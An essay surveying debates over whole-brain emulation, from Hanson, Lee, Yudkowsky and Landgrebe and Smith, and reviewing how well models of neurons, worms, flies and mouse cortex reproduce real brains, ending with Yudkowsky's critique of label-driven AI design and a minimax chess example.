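Hanson can tolerate a good deal of error in an emulation. His main claim on Overcoming Bias is that emulations could replace human workers in most of the economy, and he thinks emulations equivalent to brains on mild drugs would be plenty for that. Someone who hopes to survive as an emulation would presumably want a much smaller error δ than an employer would.

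### How far the artificial ear reaches

Hanson's main example of a successful replacement is the artificial ear, or cochlear implant, which 200,000 people had when he wrote. A microphone picks up sound, and a processor divides it into bands of pitch and assigns each band to electrodes in the inner ear, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly. Most implants have 12 to 22 electrodes, while a healthy inner ear has about 3,500 of the hair cells that do most of the signalling to the nerve. Hanson expects someone with one artificial ear and one real ear could tell them apart, but he says the artificial one performs most of the same practical functions.

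Lee, in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, answers that nobody made an artificial ear by scanning a real one. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals. They started from the ear's function and built a device that performs it in a very different way. Engineers have no such starting point for the brain, because nobody can describe what it does in enough detail.

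This account of how the devices came about seems right, and it makes the example much weaker evidence against premise 2. Engineers found the implant's channels by understanding hearing rather than by copying an ear. The implant is still evidence for decoupling, because a device with a couple of dozen channels can do a useful part of the work of a far more complicated organ.

The ear can also be replaced unusually imperfectly and still work, because its output goes to a living brain that learns, usually over months, what the unfamiliar signals mean. If an engineer replaces the whole brain, no original brain is left to compensate for the faults. The copy might adjust to its own faults, but only if the engineer has got its learning rules right. Errors also have much more opportunity to accumulate in a brain, because it feeds its own activity back into itself for decades, while signals pass through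 the ear mostly in one direction.

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson extends the example to the parts of the brain that first receive sight and sound. Researchers have imitated some of these parts, and he says that what the cells there do for the brain seems simple. He takes this as a sign that most brain cells will prove simple in the same sense. But these parts are close to the eyes and ears, where an experimenter can control the input and has a good idea of what the output is for. They may not be typical of the regions involved in planning or memory.

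### Knowing the parts without knowing the whole

Lee accused Hanson of changing his position. As Lee understood him, Hanson had said on the podcast that we could copy a brain without knowing in any detail how it works, but now he wanted to identify the brain's signals and what it does with them. Hanson answered that he only needs decent models of each *type of cell* as a signal processor. The scan would supply the arrangement of the cells, and nobody would have to know why that arrangement produces a mind.

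*Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* compares two routes to human-level AI. Programmers who write AI directly need to understand what a whole brain does well enough to replace it. An emulator needs to understand only what a brain cell does for the brain, which is to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out. The emulator can leave out how cells reproduce or defend themselves. Hanson admits that cells could still be the harder problem. There may be a simple way to build an intelligent system, even if the brain that evolved depends on complicated cells that no simple model can replace. In that case, he says, AI would come sooner by the direct route.

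Something close to Hanson's division of labour has worked for a computer chip. In 2010 a small group of enthusiasts, the Visual 6502 project, presented a simulation of a 1975 processor used in several early home computers. They photographed the bare chip, traced its roughly 3,500 transistors and the wires between them, and simulated how each transistor switches on and off. The simulation ran real programs, and they didn't have to work out what each group of transistors was for to build it.

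A person can copy a working electronic system without understanding the whole, but they need to know that a transistor is a switch and that a wire's voltage matters but its colour doesn't. The people who invent and design transistors supplied that knowledge. Nobody can yet supply the equivalent for every type of neuron, though experiments might provide it.

A similar disagreement had come up in August 2008 in the comments under a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had recommended asking anyone who says their AI will do something "just like humans" to explain, without pointing to humans, why it will work. Hanson objected that this was the wrong attitude to emulation, which makes direct use of the brain's abilities and so hardly relies on vague analogies with the brain.

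A commenter named Richard objected that anything other than an actual brain is only a model that is like a brain in some ways. He said its makers therefore have to know which features matter, and asked whether these were voltages, transfers of chemicals or tiny quantum events. He said they also have to know which abilities the model needs at the start and which it can pick up later. He didn't see how anyone could answer these questions without working out what intelligence is, unless models took extraordinarily little effort to make. Someone replied that emulation starts from a particular human brain and emulates it.

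This deals with the second half of Richard's question but not the first. An emulator doesn't have to choose which abilities to include if they all come with the scan, but someone still has to choose which physical features the scan records. The 2008 Oxford roadmap for brain emulation also considers this choice. Conscious Entities' *whole brain emulation* (2008), a piece about the roadmap, phrases it as "how low do you go?"

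Richard's exception for models that are easy to test is more important than it looks. Researchers can test a model of one cell by recording from a real cell, changing its input and checking whether the model still matches. They can do this thousands of times without a theory of intelligence, but repeating such tests on a whole person would be much harder. Hanson's plan therefore does most of its trial and error on single cells. Its weak point is any feature that shows up only in a complete, living brain over a long time, such as slow chemical changes during months of learning, because tests on single cells would miss it.

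Lee also argues that knowing all of a system's parts and rules may not be enough to work out what it will do, which would apply even if every cell model were perfect. He wrote that biologists know the chemistry of proteins well, but that predicting the shape into which an arbitrary protein folds is probably beyond any computer in our lifetimes. The general problem is *NP-hard*, which means roughly that no known method solves the worst large cases in a reasonable time.

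Protein folding is now a weaker example than when Lee used it. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It had learned from known structures and did not simulate the physics of folding, so Lee could still argue that simulating a system from its parts is hard. But a commenter had already pointed out a deeper problem with his argument: nature doesn't solve the worst cases either when it folds a protein. A brain emulator would compute each state from the one before, without having to search countless possible states for the best one. If every neuron has about the same number of connections, doubling the number of neurons roughly doubles the computation. The total may still be enormous, particularly if the cell models are detailed, but it doesn't grow as fast with the size of the brain as Lee's comparison suggests.

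### Has anyone copied biology before understanding it?

In a mailing-list reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone had ever *first* achieved a useful effect by copying biology at a low level of organisation without understanding how that level produces the effect. He wrote that one example wouldn't surprise him, but three, or a single major one, would. Cars don't copy the biochemistry of horses, and sonar doesn't copy that of bats. In his view, people favour emulation because they can imagine copying a brain cell by cell but can't imagine understanding intelligence, which reflects only the present state of our knowledge.

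Clear counterexamples are hard to find. Brewers used yeast, and doctors inoculated people against smallpox, long before anyone knew of enzymes or antibodies, but they used living things without copying them. Insulin comes closer, because the genetic engineers who put the human gene for it into bacteria in the 1970s could not have calculated how the protein would fold. By then, however, doctors had been injecting animal insulin for half a century and knew what it was for, so the copy wasn't the first to achieve the effect.

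A bacterium may be the best example of something copied without being fully understood. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that they had assembled a copy of a bacterial genome, about a million chemical letters long, from synthetic DNA. They transplanted it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under its control. An earlier attempt had failed because one letter was missing from an essential gene, an error they found by testing the genome in sections. The researchers didn't fully understand the instructions they had copied. Even in a stripped-down version that the institute published in 2016, 149 of the 473 genes had no known function.

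This shows that people can copy something before they understand it, but it answers only part of Yudkowsky's challenge. Biologists knew they had to copy the sequence of letters, and a living cell could do the rest because it already had the machinery to read DNA. A brain emulation has no such cell, so its builders would have to write the machinery themselves. That machinery would be Hanson's cell models, and the question is still how much one has to know to write them.

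The historical record is also weak evidence about feasibility, because until quite recently nobody had the means to try copying an animal's biochemistry. It is better evidence about which approach tends to succeed first, which is all that Yudkowsky claimed. In the 2008 comments he accepted that emulation might be physically possible, though he wouldn't have advised investing in it. Hanson replied that emulation would win if other approaches to AI proved hard enough, and he expected it to be feasible within about half a century. So far, AI has come first, as Yudkowsky expected. AI systems now hold conversations and write software, and nobody has emulated a human brain. But the people who trained those systems don't fully understand them either, so this is only partly the outcome he had in mind.

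### The case that it is impossible

Lee saw no reason to expect success. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that success is mathematically impossible, and they include every route to human-level AI. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They accept that brains obey the laws of physics and that AI does many narrow tasks well. In outline, their argument runs:

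1. Human-level AI would need technology at least as intelligent as people are.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, we need a mathematical model that can predict that behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such models for complex systems.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate them, and human-level AI is impossible.

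Landgrebe and Smith mean "never", and would say the same of a machine with the general abilities of a crow. They compare such a machine with a perpetual motion machine, and say that overturning their conclusion would take mathematical discoveries more far-reaching than the invention of calculus. They kept the core argument in the book's second edition (2025). *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) stresses that the limit is the supply of adequate models and has nothing to do with computing speed. According to *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023), machines can manage only a partial emulation, much as a forecast partially emulates the weather.

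Much depends on what "complex" means. In his review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists seven features that Landgrebe and Smith attribute to complex systems. The system's parts come and go, and different kinds of part interact in different ways. All the basic physical forces act at once. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down. Its boundary with its surroundings shifts. Small differences can grow large, and the system is *non-ergodic*, meaning that its path can't be predicted from averages.

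The formal core of the 2026 paper's argument is this last feature, which a betting game can illustrate. A player starts with £100 and tosses a coin in each round. Heads increases her money by 50 per cent, and tails reduces it by 40 per cent. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the average over all possible players grows by 5 per cent a round and passes £13,000 after 100 rounds. But one head and one tail together multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 100 rounds a typical player has about 50 pence. The average is large because of a few extremely lucky players, which makes it a poor guide to what any particular player will end up with.

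Someone who had only the averages would model this game badly, but a short program models it perfectly because the rule is simple and known. Non-ergodic behaviour is therefore a serious obstacle to modelling from statistics alone, but much less of one when the modeller knows the rule. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a brain's rules change along with its parts. But some of those changes probably follow rules of their own, as learning seems to, and we can't assume that nobody will find those rules.

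### What the argument would have to show

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport attacks nearly every step of Landgrebe and Smith's argument, starting with the claim that emulating the brain is the only way to human-level AI. He says the aim is to make something functionally equivalent to a human brain, which doesn't require re-creating one. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that we can't reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, when we might go by rocket. Lee would apparently agree, since he wrote in a comment that if strong AI ever arrives, it will come from understanding the brain at a high level and rebuilding its functions with more conventional software.

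This reply may be enough to defend AI, but it doesn't help brain emulation. Anyone defending brain emulation has to answer the claims about modelling directly.

Rapaport separates two meanings of "cannot". It may mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, or that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second. Their example of mathematical impossibility is the *halting problem*, the task of writing one program that decides, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no such program can exist, because assuming it does leads to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book, only a long survey of known methods that fail, supported by the opinions of great physicists. Physicists before Newton could have compiled a similar survey to argue that nobody would ever explain motion.

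Rapaport also notices that the book comes close to *defining* complex systems as ones that we can't model well enough to predict reliably. If that is the definition, the fourth premise is automatically true, and the argument depends on the fifth. To establish that the brain is complex, we would then have to show that nobody can model it well enough to predict it reliably. Pointing to its changing parts or its supply of energy would no longer be enough. Rapaport adds that a textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on says that complex systems can be understood, and calls them algorithmic.

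The third premise, that emulation requires prediction, raises the question of how good the prediction has to be. Landgrebe and Smith ask for models that are "synoptic and adequate", which Simon explains as accurate enough for the task at hand. But Rapaport thinks that in practice they demand something near perfection, for instance when they say that a self-driving car needs the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers manage without that level of reliability. He says that people get by with incomplete models of the world, and that a mind that tried to take everything into account could never act.

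Landgrebe and Smith consider an exact formula for the motions of several bodies under gravity mathematically impossible. Simon points out that engineers work around this by computing approximate orbits, and mentions DART, the mission in which NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid in 2022. The lack of an exact solution therefore isn't enough to rule out a good enough approximation of a brain, though the example doesn't show that one exists, because spacecraft are far simpler than brains.

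He also distinguishes copying a particular system from making another of the same type. We may be unable to predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but we can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. The argument from complexity seems to threaten only the copying of a particular system, and human-level AI just needs to be another system of the same type. Whole-brain emulation falls somewhere between the two, because the copy has to resemble a particular person without predicting everything that person will say.

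## What brain models have reproduced so far

Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can model a brain adequately, while Hanson expects decent models of each type of cell to be enough. Neuroscientists have built models of single neurons, of the nervous systems of a worm and a fly, and of small pieces of mammalian brain, and have compared many of them with living tissue. These comparisons show which omissions made particular models less accurate, and how much the researchers had to know to find those omissions.

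### One neuron

A neuron receives signals at thousands of synapses, most of them on branches called *dendrites*. If the combined effect is strong enough, the neuron fires a *spike*, a brief electrical pulse that travels to other neurons. The most detailed models of single cells, called *biophysical* models, divide the cell into many short compartments and compute the electrical currents in each. They run slowly, so researchers look for simpler models that give the same output.

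In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured how simple an artificial network could be and still imitate a neuron. They fed random patterns of input to a biophysical model of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron from a rat's cortex, and trained networks to predict from those inputs, millisecond by millisecond, when the model cell would fire. For comparison, they did the same with an *integrate-and-fire* neuron, a textbook simplification that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit could copy the integrate-and-fire neuron, but only a network with seven layers of 128 channels each gave a good fit for the pyramidal cell model.

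That network scored 0.9911, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike above a random millisecond without one. Scores like this make a model of rare events look better than it is. A cell that fires once a second is silent for the other 999 milliseconds, so a false-alarm rate of only 0.2 per cent would add two false spikes for every real one.

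The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers and reports that the network also did well on inputs far outside its training data. It attributes much of the difficulty to NMDA receptors, which are channels at the synapse whose current depends on the local voltage, so inputs that arrive close together can strengthen each other. When the researchers removed these receptors from the biophysical model, a network with one hidden layer could copy what remained. They found that this omission greatly changes the cell's behaviour without needing a theory of what the cell contributes to thought.

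The number of layers is less informative than it seems. In Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021), Michael London, one of the researchers, warns that the relation between a network's depth and its complexity isn't obvious. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues later copied the same cell as accurately with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, and in one variant about 8,000, where the seven-layer network had needed around 10 million. Their design is closer to a neuron, with a nonlinear rule for combining inputs and a set of slowly fading memories, of which about 20 were enough. Since the biophysical model has to solve thousands of equations, this is modest evidence for scale separation inside a single cell.

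The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out to Quanta Magazine that all of this compares one model with another. Nobody can record a real neuron's response to every pattern of input, so the biophysical model may be missing something.

In *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used recordings from three types of inhibitory neuron in human cortex. They had about 60 biophysical models of each neuron, tuned to reproduce features of its recordings, and trained one network per neuron type to copy all the models of that type. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the size of the signal.

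| Cell type | Voltage: network against biophysical model | Voltage: biophysical model against recording | Spike count: network against biophysical model | Spike count: biophysical model against recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parvalbumin | 1.7 | 13.0 | 19.3 | 42.5 |
| Somatostatin | 1.9 | 15.4 | 12.0 | 34.8 |
| VIP | 2.7 | 24.5 | 18.0 | 49.5 |

The network runs up to 3,640 times faster than the biophysical model, but most of the difference between the network and the living cell was already present in the biophysical model. Spikes take up very little of a voltage trace, so a model can have a small voltage error and still get the number of spikes badly wrong. Some of the mismatch comes from limited data and variability in the cells themselves. Ghafourpour and colleagues had only one or two recordings per cell for comparison, and when researchers repeated the same stimulus, parvalbumin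 cells stayed silent in about a fifth of the cases where they had fired before.

Human cells may be particularly hard to simplify. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of a given size copy models of human pyramidal cells less accurately than models of rat cells, and attributes this to larger dendritic trees and steeper NMDA receptor responses.

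A modeller can sometimes reproduce the effect of a missing part without modelling the part itself. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a model of only the cell body, which could not reproduce the voltage of a full model with dendrites. A small neural network then learned to supply the current that the dendrites would have sent, and the combination matched the full model closely while running up to ten times faster. The researchers had to know that the model lacked current from the dendrites, but they did not have to specify what happens inside them.

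### A worm whose wiring biologists know

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and forty years later nobody has fully emulated the worm. People who doubt that brain emulation will work often cite this.

The worm's wiring diagram was less complete than its reputation suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues note that its makers pieced it together from several animals. In 2011, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* described a major gap that had remained in the wiring of the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, adds that the diagram didn't specify which synapses excite and which inhibit. Most of the worm's neurons don't spike, so the usual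 simplified models don't fit them, and they are harder to measure than a mouse's neurons.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) directly tested how well the worm's wiring predicts its neurons' responses to one another. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in immobilised worms and recorded the other neurons' responses. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. They then activated the same neurons in a model that took its connections from the wiring diagram, the signs of those connections (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene activity, and its timing from common assumptions.

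Pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly. But over all pairs, the predicted sizes were less accurate than guessing the average response every time. Adjusting the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

Randi and colleagues suspected that the wiring diagram predicted neural responses poorly because some signals travel outside synapses. Some neurons release molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells, and a wiring diagram can't show these routes. When the team repeated the measurements in mutant worms that are bad at releasing such molecules, the wiring predicted responses better than it had in normal worms, though still not well. Drifting signals, some of which took effect in under a second, are therefore only part of the explanation. Responses also varied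 from trial to trial, so even a very good model would have failed to predict some of them.

OpenWorm, a collaborative project that began in 2011, has built a simulated worm that does basic crawling by connecting model neurons to a model body. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals go only from the neurons to the body, and the builders had to use other species to infer many properties of the worm's *ion channels*, the pores that carry electrical current through a cell's membrane.

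BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, adds feedback from the surroundings to the neurons. It has 136 neurons with 14 kinds of ion channel and a body with 96 muscles, and it reproduces the zigzag path of a worm moving towards an attractive chemical. Its builders checked the cell models against electrical recordings for five neurons and assigned values to the others by functional group. They adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings, so the resemblance doesn't count as a prediction. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) therefore treats BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour rather than a digital copy of the worm's nervous system.

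A third group, Simeon and colleagues, trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next, without modelling any biophysics. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds at most. The error shrank steadily with more data, and by extrapolation the group would need about 8,400 worms to predict two minutes ahead. That figure gives a sense of how much data it could take to make up for missing understanding with more recordings. The model also receives no sensory input, so it can't account for an unfamiliar smell or a meal that could change what the neurons do.

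The worm may be harder to model than its size suggests. Seung points out that its 300 neurons fall into about 100 types, so nearly every neuron, together with its twin on the other side of the body, needs its own model. Larger brains have far more neurons than types, so a modeller can reuse each cell model many times. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet both live as worms do. A model could presumably get many of those connections wrong and still reproduce a worm in general, though perhaps not one particular worm.

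### Flies built from their connectome

The complete connectome of the adult fruit fly's brain appeared in 2024, and Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a running model with 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. (Shiu also co-wrote *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.) Every neuron in the model is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with the same electrical properties. The strength of a connection depends on its number of synapses. Whether it excites or inhibits depends on the chemical the sending neuron releases, which a computer program inferred from images of the brain. The only other number the researchers adjusted was the effect of a single synapse. They left out chemical signals that diffuse between neurons, electrical junctions and the activity of a brain at rest.

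The model treats each neuron about as crudely as possible while still letting it fire. Yet experiments confirmed most of its predictions about which neurons drive feeding and grooming, as Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled part of the fly's visual system. The wiring alone did not determine how the cells would behave, so they took the connections among 64 cell types from the connectome and left 734 parameters, including how quickly each type responds, to be set by training. They trained the network to estimate motion in video clips, without showing it any recordings of neurons. The trained networks' predictions of how individual cell types respond agreed with some two dozen earlier studies. This is a strong result, but it depended on the researchers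 already knowing that this part of the brain detects motion. It would be harder to name a training task for the regions involved in memory or planning.

Minnick and colleagues tested what the wiring can do without doing any fitting themselves. Their model has 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly and uses the electrical properties from Shiu's model. They chose 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour and wrote down what would count as success before each test. As a control, they rewired the network so that each neuron kept the same number of connections but had different partners.

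Seven of the 15 pathways passed. When the researchers activated the sugar sensors, a motor neuron that helps extend the mouthparts fired, and also activating the bitter sensors suppressed it, as in a living fly. The motor neuron never fired in the rewired network. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2 per cent of its target's input.

Some failures pointed to a specific omission. In a living fly, a large neuron called the *giant fibre* triggers the escape jump by activating another neuron, which drives the jump muscle. In the model, the signal stopped at the giant fibre because the link between the two neurons is largely an electrical junction, and the connectome doesn't record those. The signal got through when the researchers added a connection by hand in place of the junction. A steering neuron worked only when they gave the whole network some background activity, and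 then only on the left.

The model's response to smells had a less obvious fault. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the *Kenyon cells*, which help the fly learn about odours. In the model, it activated 68 per cent, two different odours produced much the same pattern, and the activity continued after the odour was gone. The researchers weakened one class of connections to 15 per cent of their original strength, and the typical share of active Kenyon cells fell to 6.8 per cent. They knew that 68 per cent was wrong, and how far to weaken the connections, only because other people had measured living flies.

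They also gave the network a simulated body and released it in arenas with walls and smells. It reached 95 per cent of the odour sources, compared with 18 per cent for the rewired network and about 7 per cent for a random walk. When the researchers replayed the fly's own leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2 per cent.

This is impressive for a network that nobody had trained to walk anywhere. But the researchers wrote the rules that convert odours into sensor activity and motor neuron activity into steps, and some of the skill may come from those rules. The rules can't be the fly's own, because a steering neuron that turns a living fly towards its own side turns the simulated fly the other way. Still, the rewired network mostly got lost with the same rules, so the wiring must account for a good part of the skill.

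Much the same method, combining a connectome with standard model neurons, worked badly for the worm and fairly well for the fly. Seung's point about cell types may be one reason. Another is that the worm test was harder. Randi and colleagues chose mostly at random which neurons to activate, while the fly models had to reproduce pathways that biologists had picked because they have a clear effect. A fly model could reproduce all of those pathways and still be wrong about most of the other signals in the brain.

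### Fish, rats and mice

The larval zebrafish is a vertebrate with a transparent head and a brain of about 100,000 neurons. Researchers have recorded the activity of roughly 80 per cent of that brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on part of its connectome accurately predict the activity that holds the fish's eyes in position, and that models with a body reproduce its tendency to swim along with moving scenery. Most of these models cover a single circuit. Several groups have imaged the whole brain finely enough to see synapses, but they haven't finished tracing its connections.

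Nobody has a connectome for a whole mammalian brain, and early modellers had none even for a small piece of one. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005. In 2015, the project published a reconstruction of just under a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The cell models were detailed and drew on years of laboratory recordings. To wire the cells together, the team placed digital reconstructions of real neurons' shapes in a simulated block of tissue. An algorithm then chose synapses from the places where the neurons' branches touched, using statistics from the few connections measured so far. The simulated tissue reproduced several patterns of activity that experimenters had seen in real cortex. The model left out glial cells, electrical junctions and learning.

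The MICrONS project (2025) measured connections between neurons that Blue Brain had to estimate. Its researchers recorded the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Even so, the dataset is one of very few that combine structure and activity from a single animal.

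The project's best-known model is a "digital twin", a deep network trained on recordings from several mice. It predicts how each neuron responds to a video, given how the mouse is moving and where it is looking, and it doesn't use the wiring. The twin could be fitted to a new mouse with a little extra data. It also predicted responses to kinds of image that weren't in its training videos, such as drifting dots and visual noise. By the earlier definitions, it is a simulation of part of the visual cortex, not an emulation.

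The twin counts somewhat against premise 3, which says that agreement on observed behaviour doesn't show that the rest agrees. Its domain of agreement extended well beyond the videos it had learned from. Its researchers also found that what it had learned about a neuron's responses helped predict the neuron's anatomical type and some of its connections, so the fit had picked up traces of the mechanism, as Mitelut would expect. But we can use a fly model to predict what happens when a region is damaged, because the model has a counterpart of that region to remove. The twin has no synapses to cut and no receptors for a drug to block, so its builders would need recordings from damaged brains to predict the effects of damage.

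### Plastic brains

In 2009 the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain. Markram, who had promised a simulated human brain within ten years, wrote to IBM and called it a scam. He objected that the simulated neurons were far too simple.

The science writer John Horgan thought the objection applied to both of them. In Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, he compares their simulations to the plastic brains that neuroscientists keep on their desks, which have all the right parts and roughly the right colour. Neither simulation had senses or could move anything, and the activity in both looked like that of a brain asleep or having a seizure. Horgan argues, in almost the same words as premise 2, that neuroscientists don't know what a simulation has to include because they lack a basic understanding of how brains work.

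Seung's criticism is more specific and probably more damaging. He credits Markram with realistic neurons but says that Blue Brain had no well-defined criterion of success. Without one, anyone can solve a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain. He also doubts the assumption that cortical neurons connect largely by chance wherever their branches meet, because biologists had already found exceptions.

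The fly models answer much of this, though only for flies. They have senses, they produce behaviour or at least activity in known motor neurons, and their makers set out criteria in advance. The rewired control is a particularly good reply to Horgan. Rearranging the pieces of a plastic brain would not make it any worse at finding food, but rewiring the simulated fly made it much worse.

The criticism is still strong for mammals. MICrONS has begun to replace Seung's questionable assumption with measurements, and the digital twin has a clear criterion of success, but no model of a mammal's whole brain yet produces the animal's behaviour from its own wiring. Size is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations approaching the size of a human brain as feasibility tests with simplified biology. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* says that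 computers can now run spiking models of an entire hemisphere, but that such a model makes so many assumptions and needs so much computation that it is hard to explore or to fit to an individual.

### What a minimal emulation would need

Zanichelli and colleagues have now proposed at least a draft of the criterion Seung demanded. They grade models on seven scales that run from pure simulation to emulation, and a minimal brain emulation has to reach a set level on each. The table shows both ends of every scale, and its last column describes the fly model of Minnick and colleagues for comparison.

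| Scale | Lowest level | Highest level | Fly model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Measured connectome |
| Neurons included | Part of one brain area | Roughly the whole body | Brain and nerve cord |
| Cell types | One | Many, perhaps including non-neuronal cells | One set of equations, with exciting and inhibiting versions |
| Plasticity | None | Connections that grow and disappear | One group of synapses, in learning tests |
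| Detail of each neuron | Simple network unit | Several compartments | A single point that spikes |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | Dopamine only, in learning tests |
| Time resolution | None or very coarse | Microseconds or faster | About the length of a spike |

Zanichelli and colleagues rate what a brain model does on separate scales, including how complex its behaviour is, whether it copes with conditions outside its data, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years. They rated existing models of several species, and none scored highly on every scale.

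These scales measure how much biology a model contains, and only indirectly whether it contains enough. A model could score highly by including ten kinds of detail that make no difference. To find out which details are necessary, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend studying worms, fish and flies, and collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animals. Such datasets are extremely rare, most connectomes include little molecular data, and models still largely omit neuromodulation. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any brain at once, which makes it hard to check a whole-brain model.

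### How the missing details came to light

Modellers can repair most of the published failures. Minnick and colleagues could explain the broken escape pathway because biologists had found the electrical junction years earlier. Randi and colleagues had to look harder, but they could compare normal worms with a mutant that lacked the suspected signals. Both groups needed a living animal that they or earlier researchers could experiment on, but not a theory of how a nervous system produces behaviour.

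This supports the weaker version of premise 2, which is only about what people can tell *in advance*. It also shows why the premise matters more for larger brains. Nobody can stimulate a person's neurons one at a time or breed people who lack a suspected signal, so researchers would have to rely on what they learn from animals. Some of that should apply to humans, since human neurons also have NMDA receptors and electrical junctions. Features unique to human brains would be much harder to find.

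Most of these tests are also short. They follow a neuron for about a second, a worm for several minutes, or a fly for one walk through an arena. Real connections between neurons grow and disappear over days and months. The fly model leaves this out, but it could still have reached every odour source because no walk lasted long enough for the omission to affect the result.

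## AI designs that copy the appearance of a mind

Someone who models a fly's brain can compare the model with a fly and fix what doesn't match. Most AI designers have no brain scan to check their work against and aren't trying to copy any particular brain. Some of them take a feature of minds or brains, such as common sense or many interconnected units, build a program around it and hope the program will be intelligent. They are like the builder in the breaker's yard, who knew that cars have pedals. Yudkowsky attacked designs of this kind in a series of blog posts in 2007 and 2008.

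### Boxes with mental words on them

*Dreams of AI Design* (2008) begins with Aristotle, who thought the brain cools the blood and that people are calm and contemplative because their brains are large. An engineer who believed this might try to make a computer more contemplative by refrigerating it.

The plan is a diagram with an arrow from a box labelled "cold" to a box labelled "contemplative". It seems informative because we can imagine ourselves in a contemplative mood and predict that the machine would think before acting and not let people rush it. Yudkowsky calls this *empathic inference*, which means using one's own brain to predict another system without modelling how that system works. The diagram contributes nothing to the prediction. Changing the first label to "lots of neurons" and writing "emergence" on the arrow doesn't help, because we still have to imagine a person to predict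 what the machine would do.

Empathic inference works quite well between people because they have the same sort of brain. An engineer can't rely on it when designing a machine, because a machine has only the parts somebody puts in.

A label in a design does no harm when somebody can make the part it names. The plan of a car can have a box marked "brakes" because factories make brakes. Yudkowsky's complaint applies when nobody can make the part and the label hides this. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976. He suggested that a programmer who had named a routine UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believed that it understood.

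### What a principle supplies

Yudkowsky uses chess as one example of a real explanation. Saying that a chess program should make good moves, that good moves are those likely to win, and that these moves are prudent doesn't bring us any closer to writing the program. Progress starts with *minimax search*, in which the program looks ahead and assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program.

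Suppose the program looks two moves ahead, one for each side, and then counts the pieces using the traditional values of nine for a queen, three for a knight and one for a pawn. It has three moves to consider, and the numbers show what it gains or loses with each.

| Program's move | If the opponent captures something | If the opponent does something else | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a knight that a pawn defends | −6 | +3 | −6 |
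| Pawn takes a pawn that another pawn defends | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Queen retreats, leaving a pawn undefended | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The program picks the exchange of pawns because that move has the best worst case. To look further ahead, it applies the same rule repeatedly, taking the largest value on its own turns and the smallest on the opponent's. Every step consists of listing legal moves or comparing numbers, so the programmer never has to define prudence.

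We can also use the rule to predict mistakes without imagining a careless chess player. A program that looked only one move ahead would calculate a gain of three points, take the knight and lose its queen.

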